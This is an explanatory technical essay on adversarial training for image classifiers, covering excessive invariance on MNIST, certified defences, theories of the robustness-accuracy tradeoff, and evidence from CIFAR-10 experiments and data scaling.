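The evidence for excessive invariance comes mostly from MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether models agreed with people on altered digits that people had read as a different digit from the original. The table compares this agreement with robust accuracy, for which the original label counts as correct. Every model classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

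| Model | Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 bound of 2 | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% |

Binary-ABS is the simplest example of how a defence can cause this insensitivity. It rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. A background pixel raised from 0 to 0.4 still rounds to 0, so rounding erases a new stroke of that brightness, even if people can read it.

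The undefended model did best but was still wrong on two thirds of the digits altered at 0.3, so adversarial training made an existing weakness worse. The undefended model was right more often at 0.4 because a larger change towards the new digit is more likely to change a model's answer.

The sample was small, probably 21 digits, because all the published percentages at 0.3 correspond to whole numbers out of 21. The undefended model therefore probably got seven right and the one trained at 0.3 got none. If each success had been equally likely to come from either model, all seven would have come from the undefended one less than 1% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The undefended model also had a different architecture from some of the others, which could explain part of the difference.

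In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues used the same network throughout, so differences in architecture could not affect the comparison. They trained it with ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4, and its agreement with people fell as the bound rose. The effect also extended beyond the training bound. A model trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended model at recognising digits whose class had been changed by perturbations of 0.3 or more.

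These two results are compatible because the tests use different perturbations. An attacker trying to reduce robust accuracy can search for whichever direction the model handles worst. The class-changing digits move towards a particular new digit, whether or not the model is weak in that direction. So a model can be insensitive to a faint extra stroke and still be easy to fool with a pattern designed to fool it.

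### A certificate for the wrong answers

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the bound can change the model's answer. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues built such a model for MNIST, certified to give the correct original label to at least 87% of test digits under every perturbation of up to 0.4.

This model gave the original label to 96 of the 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm had altered with a perturbation limit of 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of those digits according to the paper's results section, or 60% according to its introduction. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand.

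Most of the 63% agreement comes from digits that people still gave their original label. People changed their answer on only about 37 of the 100 digits, so a model that always repeated the original label would also score about 63%. The certified model departed from the original label four times, so it can have matched at most four of the 37 changes. The handmade digits show the same pattern, since 88% of them had changed class and the model's labels matched people's on the other 12% or so.

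The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the model keeps the original label within the certified ball. If an image in the ball looks like a different digit to people, the model must mislabel it.

### Why ordinary test scores hide the damage

It is puzzling that a model can miss so many changes of class and still classify ordinary digits almost perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task. Each input has a true class z, which is +1 or −1, and two features matter:

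- x<sub>1</sub> is always half of z, so it is +0.5 or −0.5. The labelling oracle uses only its sign.
- x<sub>2</sub> is +1 or −1. In the world at large it is nearly unrelated to the class, and matches z only 50.5% of the time.

A dataset is usually tidier than the world it comes from. The people who made MNIST centred the digits and left out odd cases, which can strengthen accidental correlations. In the artificial dataset, suppose that x<sub>2</sub> matches z 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x<sub>1</sub>, but not that of x<sub>2</sub>. Leaving out a small rate of labelling errors and many faint features that Tramèr and colleagues also include, two simple rules compare as follows:

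| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle under attack | Accuracy outside the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x<sub>1</sub> (true rule) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sign of x<sub>2</sub> | 99% | 99% | 0% | 50.5% |

Adversarial training at this bound favours the rule based on x<sub>2</sub>, an *overly robust feature*. Because the test data was tidied in the same way as the training data, the rule scores 99% on new test examples, both with and without an attack. Showing that the rule is wrong requires inputs from outside the dataset, labelled by the oracle.

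Tramèr and colleagues suggest a similar feature in MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half. This number predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, though it should be a poor predictor for handwritten digits in general. It survives changes of up to 0.4 per pixel because nearly all pixels start close to black or white. The certified model is stronger evidence that such features exist, since it couldn't be accurate on new test digits throughout a ball of radius 0.4 unless some feature of the data predicted the class and survived changes of that size.

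In the artificial task, adversarial training favors the wrong rule only if the bound is larger than 0.5, where a perturbation can change the true class. Below 0.5, the true rule is both accurate and robust. Yet in the MNIST experiments, even models trained with bounds below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on class-changing digits. False labels can hardly explain this, because people could only just read the new strokes at 0.3, so perturbations of less than 0.1 should leave almost every digit's class unchanged.

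A plausible explanation is that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance between features before the bound is large enough to change the class. At a bound of 0.3, the attacker can weaken x<sub>1</sub> from 0.5 to 0.2, leaving 40%, and x<sub>2</sub> from 1 to 0.7, leaving 70%. Training could then push a network that adds up evidence from both to rely more on x<sub>2</sub>. The copied labels would all be true, but the network would still become less responsive to the feature that defines the class. Tramèr and colleagues don't prove this, and nobody has tested it directly.

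They tried to weaken overly robust features by *data augmentation*, which adds altered versions of the training pictures. They rotated and shifted each digit slightly before perturbing it, so that rules based on the exact position of strokes became less useful. The resulting models agreed with people more often on digits altered at 0.4, which supports the idea that accidental features of the tidy dataset contribute to excessive invariance. However, models trained with large bounds still did worse than the undefended one, so either some of these features remained or something else contributes too.

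### Training on digits whose class has changed

A more direct remedy is to train the network on class-changing digits with the correct labels. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) made 500 such digits with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. The researchers trained networks with these labels and, separately, with the labels the algorithm supplied. They tested the networks on 100 digits altered by hand and counted an answer as correct if it matched the human label.

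| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people on handmade digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and altered digits together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

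Training on the algorithm's labels reduced agreement with people to 28.0%, while training on human labels raised it to 67.0%. This difference is the best evidence that wrong labels can cause harm. But the experiment concentrated the wrong labels in a separate round of training, so it doesn't measure how much harm they cause in ordinary adversarial training, where they occur among thousands of correct ones.

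When Rauter and colleagues combined both kinds of training, agreement was 13.1 percentage points higher than after adversarial training alone, but robust accuracy was 9.9 points lower. Some of the improvement could have come from weaker adversarial training. If agreement fell in a straight line as robust accuracy rose from 0% to 88.9%, a network with 79.0% robust accuracy would agree with people about 60% of the time. The combined network agreed 71.0% of the time, so the corrected digits probably helped.

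Correct labels on 500 digits repaired part of the damage from adversarial training, but they didn't bring agreement back to the ordinary network's 80.0%. Human-labelled digits didn't improve the ordinary network, whose agreement slipped to 77.9%. The results are rough because each robustness figure comes from about 100 test digits and performance fluctuated during training. At one point the combined network reached 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement, but choosing that point by its test results exaggerates the method's success.

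### Changing the perturbation instead of the label

Other remedies avoid doubtful labels by using smaller perturbations on some pictures. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced the training perturbations on *boundary samples* in CIFAR-10, either to 0.8 brightness levels, a tenth of the usual bound, or to zero. Boundary samples are training pictures that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of 0.8 levels can make it misclassify.

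Weakening the attacks on boundary samples during training hardly changed robust accuracy, and perturbations of a suitable size improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other pictures instead sharply reduced robust accuracy. Full-strength attacks on boundary samples therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy without adding much robustness.

Wang and colleagues selected boundary samples by how close they were to the network's boundary, which may be far from where people's answers change. A change of less than one brightness level can change the network's answer on a picture that every viewer finds obvious. We would expect reducing the perturbations to help if boundary samples were the pictures most likely to change class, but it may help simply because the network no longer has to bend its boundary around difficult examples.

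Wang and colleagues themselves don't blame changed labels. They assume that a perturbed picture keeps its meaning and argue that the network's internal representation fails to follow the change in the input. Their ideal network would satisfy

$$h(x+\mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta) - h(x)\big)$$

for every layer h and every μ between 0 and 1, where Δ is the perturbation. Applying half of the perturbation would then move the representation half as far. The network's final answer should stay the same, but its internal response should register the change. To encourage this, they combine the smaller perturbations with an extra training term. It makes the prediction for a blend of two perturbed versions of a picture match the same blend of the predictions for the unperturbed versions. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 more recent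 ones on three datasets.

That remedy could also reduce harm from changed labels, because it lets the network respond to a perturbation without changing its answer. But it should help just as much if no label ever became false, so its success isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

Larger bounds are a better test, because more pictures should change class within them. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) introduces oracle-aligned adversarial training for perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 bound. It reports better robustness than three leading methods at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and some improvement at 8/255. If changed labels were the main problem, the advantage should be much larger at 16/255 than at 8/255, and larger still on pictures that people say have changed class. An overall improvement at both bounds doesn't establish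 that changed labels are the main problem.

The same paper links class changes to a picture's contrast. Suppose a grey bird is 30 brightness levels darker than the sky behind it. At a bound of 16, an attacker can make the bird vanish by lightening it 15 levels and darkening the sky 15 levels. At a bound of 8, a difference of at least 14 levels remains. A bird 100 levels darker than the sky would stay visible at both bounds. As a bound shared by all pictures increases, it is therefore likely to become too large for faint objects before it becomes too large for clear ones.

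### When the harm could matter

Perturbations that look like another class mostly arise when the attacked network is already robust. Early in adversarial training, the network still resembles a standard one, so nearly all the labels copied from original images to their perturbed versions should be correct. Wrong labels should become more common later, as the network becomes more robust.

Robust overfitting also occurs late in training, but its timing suggests memorisation rather than a sudden change in what the perturbations look like. Dong and colleagues report that it starts when the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network, is first cut. Smaller steps let a network fit individual pictures more closely, but they would not suddenly make perturbations look more like other animals.

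Their ResNet-18 was also much less robust than Bartoldson and colleagues' model, with a peak of 47% compared with 74%. When AutoAttack targeted that stronger model, people mislabeled about an additional 6.6% of the test set. If the three raters were typical, at least that share of the copied labels was noisy. The attacks used to train the ResNet-18 probably changed people's answers less often, because they were weaker and the network was less robust. Much of the noise behind its overfitting may therefore have come from faint patterns that conflict with the label only statistically.

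More data should reduce the harm from memorised labels. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model mainly on 300 million generated pictures, few of which it saw more than twice, so it had little opportunity to memorise individual errors. But more data can't correct a consistent error. If adversarial training assigns the label "horse" to every dog-like picture that is close to a picture of a horse, the network will learn that rule more reliably from a larger dataset.

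The problem may also become harder to notice as the network learns the rule. When an attack turns a horse into a dog, the picture keeps the label "horse". While the network still correctly answers "dog", the loss is high, so the attack tends to produce that picture and training pushes the network toward the wrong answer. Once the network answers "horse", the loss is low and the attack tends to produce other pictures instead. Counting invalid pictures at the end of training could therefore miss changes of class that the network has already learned to ignore.

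The perturbation bound matters at least as much as the stage of training. According to the labelling studies, false labels are a serious concern on MNIST at bounds of 0.3 and above, but only a small concern on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where they mostly affect very robust models. They should be more common at larger CIFAR-10 bounds. Tramèr and colleagues mention two defences that aim for robustness at 32/255. With perturbations of that size, Tsipras and colleagues could gradually turn pictures of one CIFAR-10 class into pictures of another.

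Most of the clean accuracy that robust models lose on CIFAR-10 probably has a cause other than false labels. If false labels were the main cause, models should lose more accuracy on datasets where more pictures can change class. At least 14% of MNIST digits can change class at a perturbation size of 0.3, yet Tramèr and colleagues' adversarially trained model still classified 99% of clean digits correctly. Far fewer CIFAR-10 pictures change class at 8/255, but robust models lose much more clean accuracy on that dataset. The comparison isn't exact, because MNIST is a much easier dataset.

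## Conflicts between robustness and accuracy when the class stays the same

False labels are probably too rare on CIFAR-10 to account for the eight points of clean accuracy that robust models lose there on average. Two other explanations work even if no perturbation changes the class. Robust training may force a model to give up information that a standard model uses, or it may need more pictures than the dataset contains. More pictures would fix only the second problem.

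### Giving up useful information

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the class with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1, where η is a small positive number.

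Suppose p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. A single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is wrong for one input in 20, so a standard classifier relies mainly on the weak ones.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η, can only lower the strong feature from 1 to 0.94. But the same attack shifts the weak features of a +1 input from an average of 0.03 to −0.03, where they would be for class −1. A classifier that uses only their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

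The theorem covers every possible classifier, including those that mix the two kinds of feature. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the ceiling is 19 × 0.01, or 19%. A count of 1,000 inputs shows where this number comes from. The strong feature points to the true class on about 950 of them and to the wrong class on about 50. The weak features, taken together, are right on those 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only ten errors, so it must follow the weak features over the strong one on at least 40 of those 50, or 80%.

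The attack reverses the weak features on every input. The 950 inputs on which all the features agreed now contain a conflict, and they look just like the other 50 did before the attack. The classifier again follows the weak features 80% of the time, so it gets 760 of these inputs wrong and 190 right. On the other 50, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong class, so the total is 190 correct answers out of 1,000.

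The ceiling on robust accuracy rises to 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%. A classifier can reach 95% on both by using only the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for one kind of linear classifier, adversarial training produces this solution, while ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy.

### Questioning the premises

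The theorem depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy. In general, the loss of clean accuracy can't exceed the strong feature's error rate, which is 5% in the example. For this to explain a loss of eight points on CIFAR-10, the robust features would have to be misleading or insufficient for about 8% of the pictures.

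People may be a counterexample, because they recognise most of the pictures and small perturbations hardly affect their judgement. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when training removes those features. This claim is weaker than the theorem's, because it attributes the conflict to how current models learn rather than to the task itself.

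The theorem also assumes that no combination of the weak features is robust. This assumption holds because the attacker can move each feature by 2η, the full distance between the class means. If the attacker could move each feature by only 0.015, half of η, the average for class +1 would fall from 0.03 to 0.015, and its sign would still be right 93% of the time. With 40,000 weak features instead of 10,000, it would be right 99.9% of the time.

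Photographs may contain combinations of weak features that survive an attack. Each pixel in the dark stripe on a tabby cat is only weakly related to the class, but neighbouring pixels darken together, often by far more than eight brightness levels, so a network that combines them has a robust feature. The artificial task excludes such patterns by making the weak features independent and the differences between the classes smaller than the attack.

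Whether the class stays the same in this task is also debatable. If the true class is the most probable label under the data distribution, the attack changes it, because once the weak features point to class −1, they typically outweigh the strong feature by more than a million to one. Under that definition, the theorem describes another conflict between a copied label and the data.

If the true class is whatever a panel of people would answer, and people see only the strong feature, the attack doesn't change the class. But then the panel disagrees with 5% of the dataset's labels. The robust classifier always agrees with the panel, so it loses accuracy only on those labels.

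### Evidence from real pictures

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the class, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold. When they gave an ordinary classifier only the most strongly correlated pixels, it became more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. This is what we would expect from the theorem, although some of the weak correlations could be accidents of a limited training set.

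They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ bounds and tested each one at the bound used in training:

| Bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Changing a picture by at most two brightness levels should almost never change its class, yet at that bound the network already lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy. This is further evidence that false labels aren't the main cause of the decline. Lost information and a shortage of data could each produce the same decline, so this result doesn't distinguish between them.

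*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 standard ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. On a curve fitted to the results, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool a model is about two thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. A model that can tell similar breeds of dog apart has to respond to small differences, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. But the 18 models differed in many ways besides accuracy, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself made them easier to fool.

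### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that Pang and colleagues later modified. It starts from the fact that a model can fail under attack in two ways. It may already be wrong about the original picture, or it may be right about the original but have its decision boundary within ε of it. The robust error is the sum of the two:

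$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

R<sub>nat</sub> is the natural error, the share of clean pictures that the model gets wrong. R<sub>bdy</sub> is the boundary error, the share that it gets right until someone attacks them. TRADES has a separate term for each:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in B(x)} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term compares the model's answer on the original picture with the label. The second compares its answers on the original and perturbed pictures, and 1/λ sets the weight of this second term. The formula of Mądry and colleagues uses a single term for both purposes, with no way to adjust the balance between them.

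Zhang and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031, with the boundary error worked out here by subtraction:

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

With the lower weight, TRADES had slightly lower natural and boundary error than the older method, so part of the apparent conflict can come from the training method. Raising the weight increased natural error by 3.7 points and reduced boundary error by 11.2 points.

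As the weight grows, each further point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. In a smaller network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, with a bound of 0.1, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

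The split doesn't prove that the two errors must conflict, because both could be zero. To show that a conflict is possible, Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. The classifier that labels every segment correctly has a natural error of 0 and a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% for both. But the attacks in this example change the true class, so the correct classifier fails only under the constant definition.

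### Robustness needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but is hard to find. The inputs of each class form a round cloud in d dimensions, and the two clouds have opposite centres. In this setting, one example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error.

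For instance, suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4. The simplest learner takes one example of class +1 and uses its features as weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. For new inputs of class +1, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,700, so it is almost never negative.

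The learned weights are very noisy, though. They range from about −7 to 9, while the right weight for every feature is 1. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.5 can lower the total by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 16,500 here. That is enough to turn a total of 10,000 negative, so nearly every attack succeeds.

With 25 examples, the learner can use their average as its weights, which cuts the noise in each weight to a fifth. The same attack now lowers the total by only about 5,400, and the classifier is both accurate and robust. The learner needed the 24 extra examples mainly for robustness, because one example was almost enough for clean accuracy.

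Schmidt and colleagues prove that a better algorithm can't remove the need for more examples. For a fixed ℓ∞ bound, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with √d, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. With too few examples, any learning method has a robust error close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

They also explain why MNIST is easier. In a second artificial task, every feature is either +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers still need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on real digits, however, rounding also erased the faint strokes that made people see a different digit.

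On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified its training pictures almost perfectly even under attack. On test pictures, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on the training pictures, but its robustness did not extend to new ones.

This result explains low robust accuracy better than it explains a loss of clean accuracy. In the task with 10,000 features, the examples that make the classifier robust also make its weights more precise, so clean accuracy does not fall. Something else must explain why adversarial training makes a network less accurate on clean images than ordinary training on the same dataset does.

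### How correct examples can make a model worse

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen even if every copied label is correct and the target function is perfectly robust. The explanation depends on how a learner selects among the many functions that fit a small training set.

In a version of their simplest example, each input has three features, and the target is the first feature plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner has one training example, the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1).

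We now add a perturbed example, (1, 1, 0). Its target is also 1, so the copied label is correct. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). This improves the first weight but also gives a weight of 0.5 to the second feature, whose weight should be 0.

Whether this helps depends on the inputs the model will receive. Suppose the features average zero and vary independently, with a variance of 1 for the first and 9 for the second. Training on the perturbed example then raises the mean squared error from 1 × 1² = 1 to 1 × 0.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 2.5. The model now gives the right answer for both versions of the training input, but its predictions for ordinary inputs are worse on average.

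Clean accuracy falls because the learner favours small weights regardless of how much each feature varies. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit, and this preference would no longer matter. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore expect the loss of clean accuracy to disappear with unlimited data. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images.

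Tsipras and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. Adversarial training sometimes helped when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered clean accuracy once there were many. A result by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, could reconcile the findings. In their artificial task, the gap caused by a weak attacker first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. The gap never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true class.

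### Using pictures without labels

The example also suggests a remedy. Inputs without labels are enough to reveal that the second feature varies much more than the first, so that an error in its weight is expensive. A learner that knows this can look for weights that fit both examples and, on the unlabelled inputs, give predictions as close as possible to those of the standard model. In the example, the best choice is (0.9, 0.1, 1):

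| Training | Weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Original and perturbed examples | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| Both examples and unlabelled inputs | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 |

The general method is *robust self-training*. A standard model labels a large collection of unlabelled pictures, and a second model is then trained adversarially on these and the original dataset. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear prediction without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's clean error is never higher than the standard model's. In this setting, its robust error equals its clean error, and robust error can't be lower than that.

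They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures, using the same network design throughout:

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
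| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With PGD, the unlabelled pictures raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. The standard model also improved when it had the same pictures. With them, clean accuracy was 96.4% for the standard model and 91.8% for the PGD model, a gap of 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 when neither model had them.

A shortage of data therefore caused a good part of the original loss. The remaining 4.6 points might disappear with more pictures, or they might persist because there is information that a robust model can't use. The proof doesn't settle which, because it assumes that the target function is robust and that the model can represent it.

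A limit on what networks can represent is a less likely cause of the conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images. When Yang and colleagues also trained their networks on the test images, the networks reached almost perfect accuracy under attack.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

When data is scarce, adversarial training can even lower the robust accuracy it is meant to improve. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) analyses a task in which only the first feature depends on the class and the rest are noise. The attacker can weaken the first feature but can't reverse its sign, so the true class never changes.

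Suppose there are 1,000 features and 50 training examples. The first feature is +6 or −6 depending on the class, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With so few examples, a classifier can also separate the classes using accidental differences in the noise. Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses both, with a weight of 12 on the first feature and a combined weight of about 9 on the noise.

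An attacker who can move the first feature by up to 4.5 pulls every training example in to +1.5 or −1.5. The first feature now separates the examples less well than the accidental differences do, so adversarial training cuts its weight from 12 to 3 and leaves the weight on the noise at about 9. The table gives the approximate errors on new inputs according to their formula, for typical noise:

| Training | Clean error | Robust error |
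|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 2% |
| Adversarial | 2% | 31% |

The adversarially trained classifier responds less to changes in the first feature because it relies less on that feature. But no other feature indicates the class, so the classifier makes far more mistakes overall.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal in real images. They used a small subset of CIFAR-10 and let the attacker cover part of each image with a black square of two by two pixels. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when there were few training images, and a lower one when there were many. They report similar results for images of birds that they darkened or blurred.

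These attacks target the object directly, whereas an attacker with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 usually does better by changing faint patterns across the image, which may have little to do with the object's shape. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, adversarial training raises robust accuracy at that bound from near zero to over 40%, so the reversal doesn't apply to the usual benchmark. A milder form of the same mechanism could still reduce clean accuracy there, if weakening the real features makes a network rely more on chance patterns in the training set.

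### Where the gap stands

Since 2018, clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen together. The model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 can be compared with the earliest one in terms of the two kinds of error:

| Model | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

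Both errors fell by about half, even though the newer model was tested with AutoAttack, a stronger attack than the earlier one. Clean accuracy rose along with robustness, so the gains in robustness did not all come from giving up useful information. Much of the early loss in clean accuracy must therefore have come from limited data, small models or poor training methods.

Standard models have improved too. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, roughly six points above their own model. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey is about as far behind, and the average gap Bunzel measured on ImageNet is somewhat larger. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the best current methods may do better.

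It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap more data would close. The extra pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues used came from image generators, and a generator can't supply more information about cats than it learned from its own training pictures. The quality of the pictures also mattered. With a poor generator, the best use of ten times more computation was a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times more pictures. With one of the best generators, it was a model 3.6 times larger and 2.7 times more pictures, because each extra picture helped more.

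By choosing model and dataset sizes this way, they matched the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for each prediction. Their largest run used a very large amount of computation but raised the record for robust accuracy by only about three points.

For changes outside the usual norm bounds, increasing model size also seems to help more than adding training data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models against changes such as coloured masks, blur and unusual artistic styles. The models were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be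 larger, so these figures don't cleanly separate the two effects. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data.

### When robust training improves accuracy

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, Tsipras and colleagues measured 99.41% clean accuracy after adversarial training and 99.31% after ordinary training. This difference of ten digits in 10,000 could be chance, but they found clearer gains when they trained on only a small part of the dataset. With few examples, adversarial training works like other forms of data augmentation, since a good classifier should give every perturbed version of a digit the same label.

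Rotations and shifts give a better test, because a slightly turned picture of a horse plainly still shows a horse. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. For each training picture, they tried ten random combinations and used the one that the model handled worst:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
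|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Worst of ten | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Worst of ten, with unlabelled pictures | 95.8% | 75.1% |

Training against these changes greatly improved robustness and slightly improved clean accuracy. Like ordinary adversarial training, the method picks a harmful change and keeps the original label, but it differs mainly in how the changes affect the picture. A rotated horse keeps its outline, its proportions and most of its coat's texture, so the model can become robust while still using all of them. An ℓ∞ perturbation of eight brightness levels can reverse the faint texture while leaving the outline intact, so a model that resists it cannot rely on that texture.
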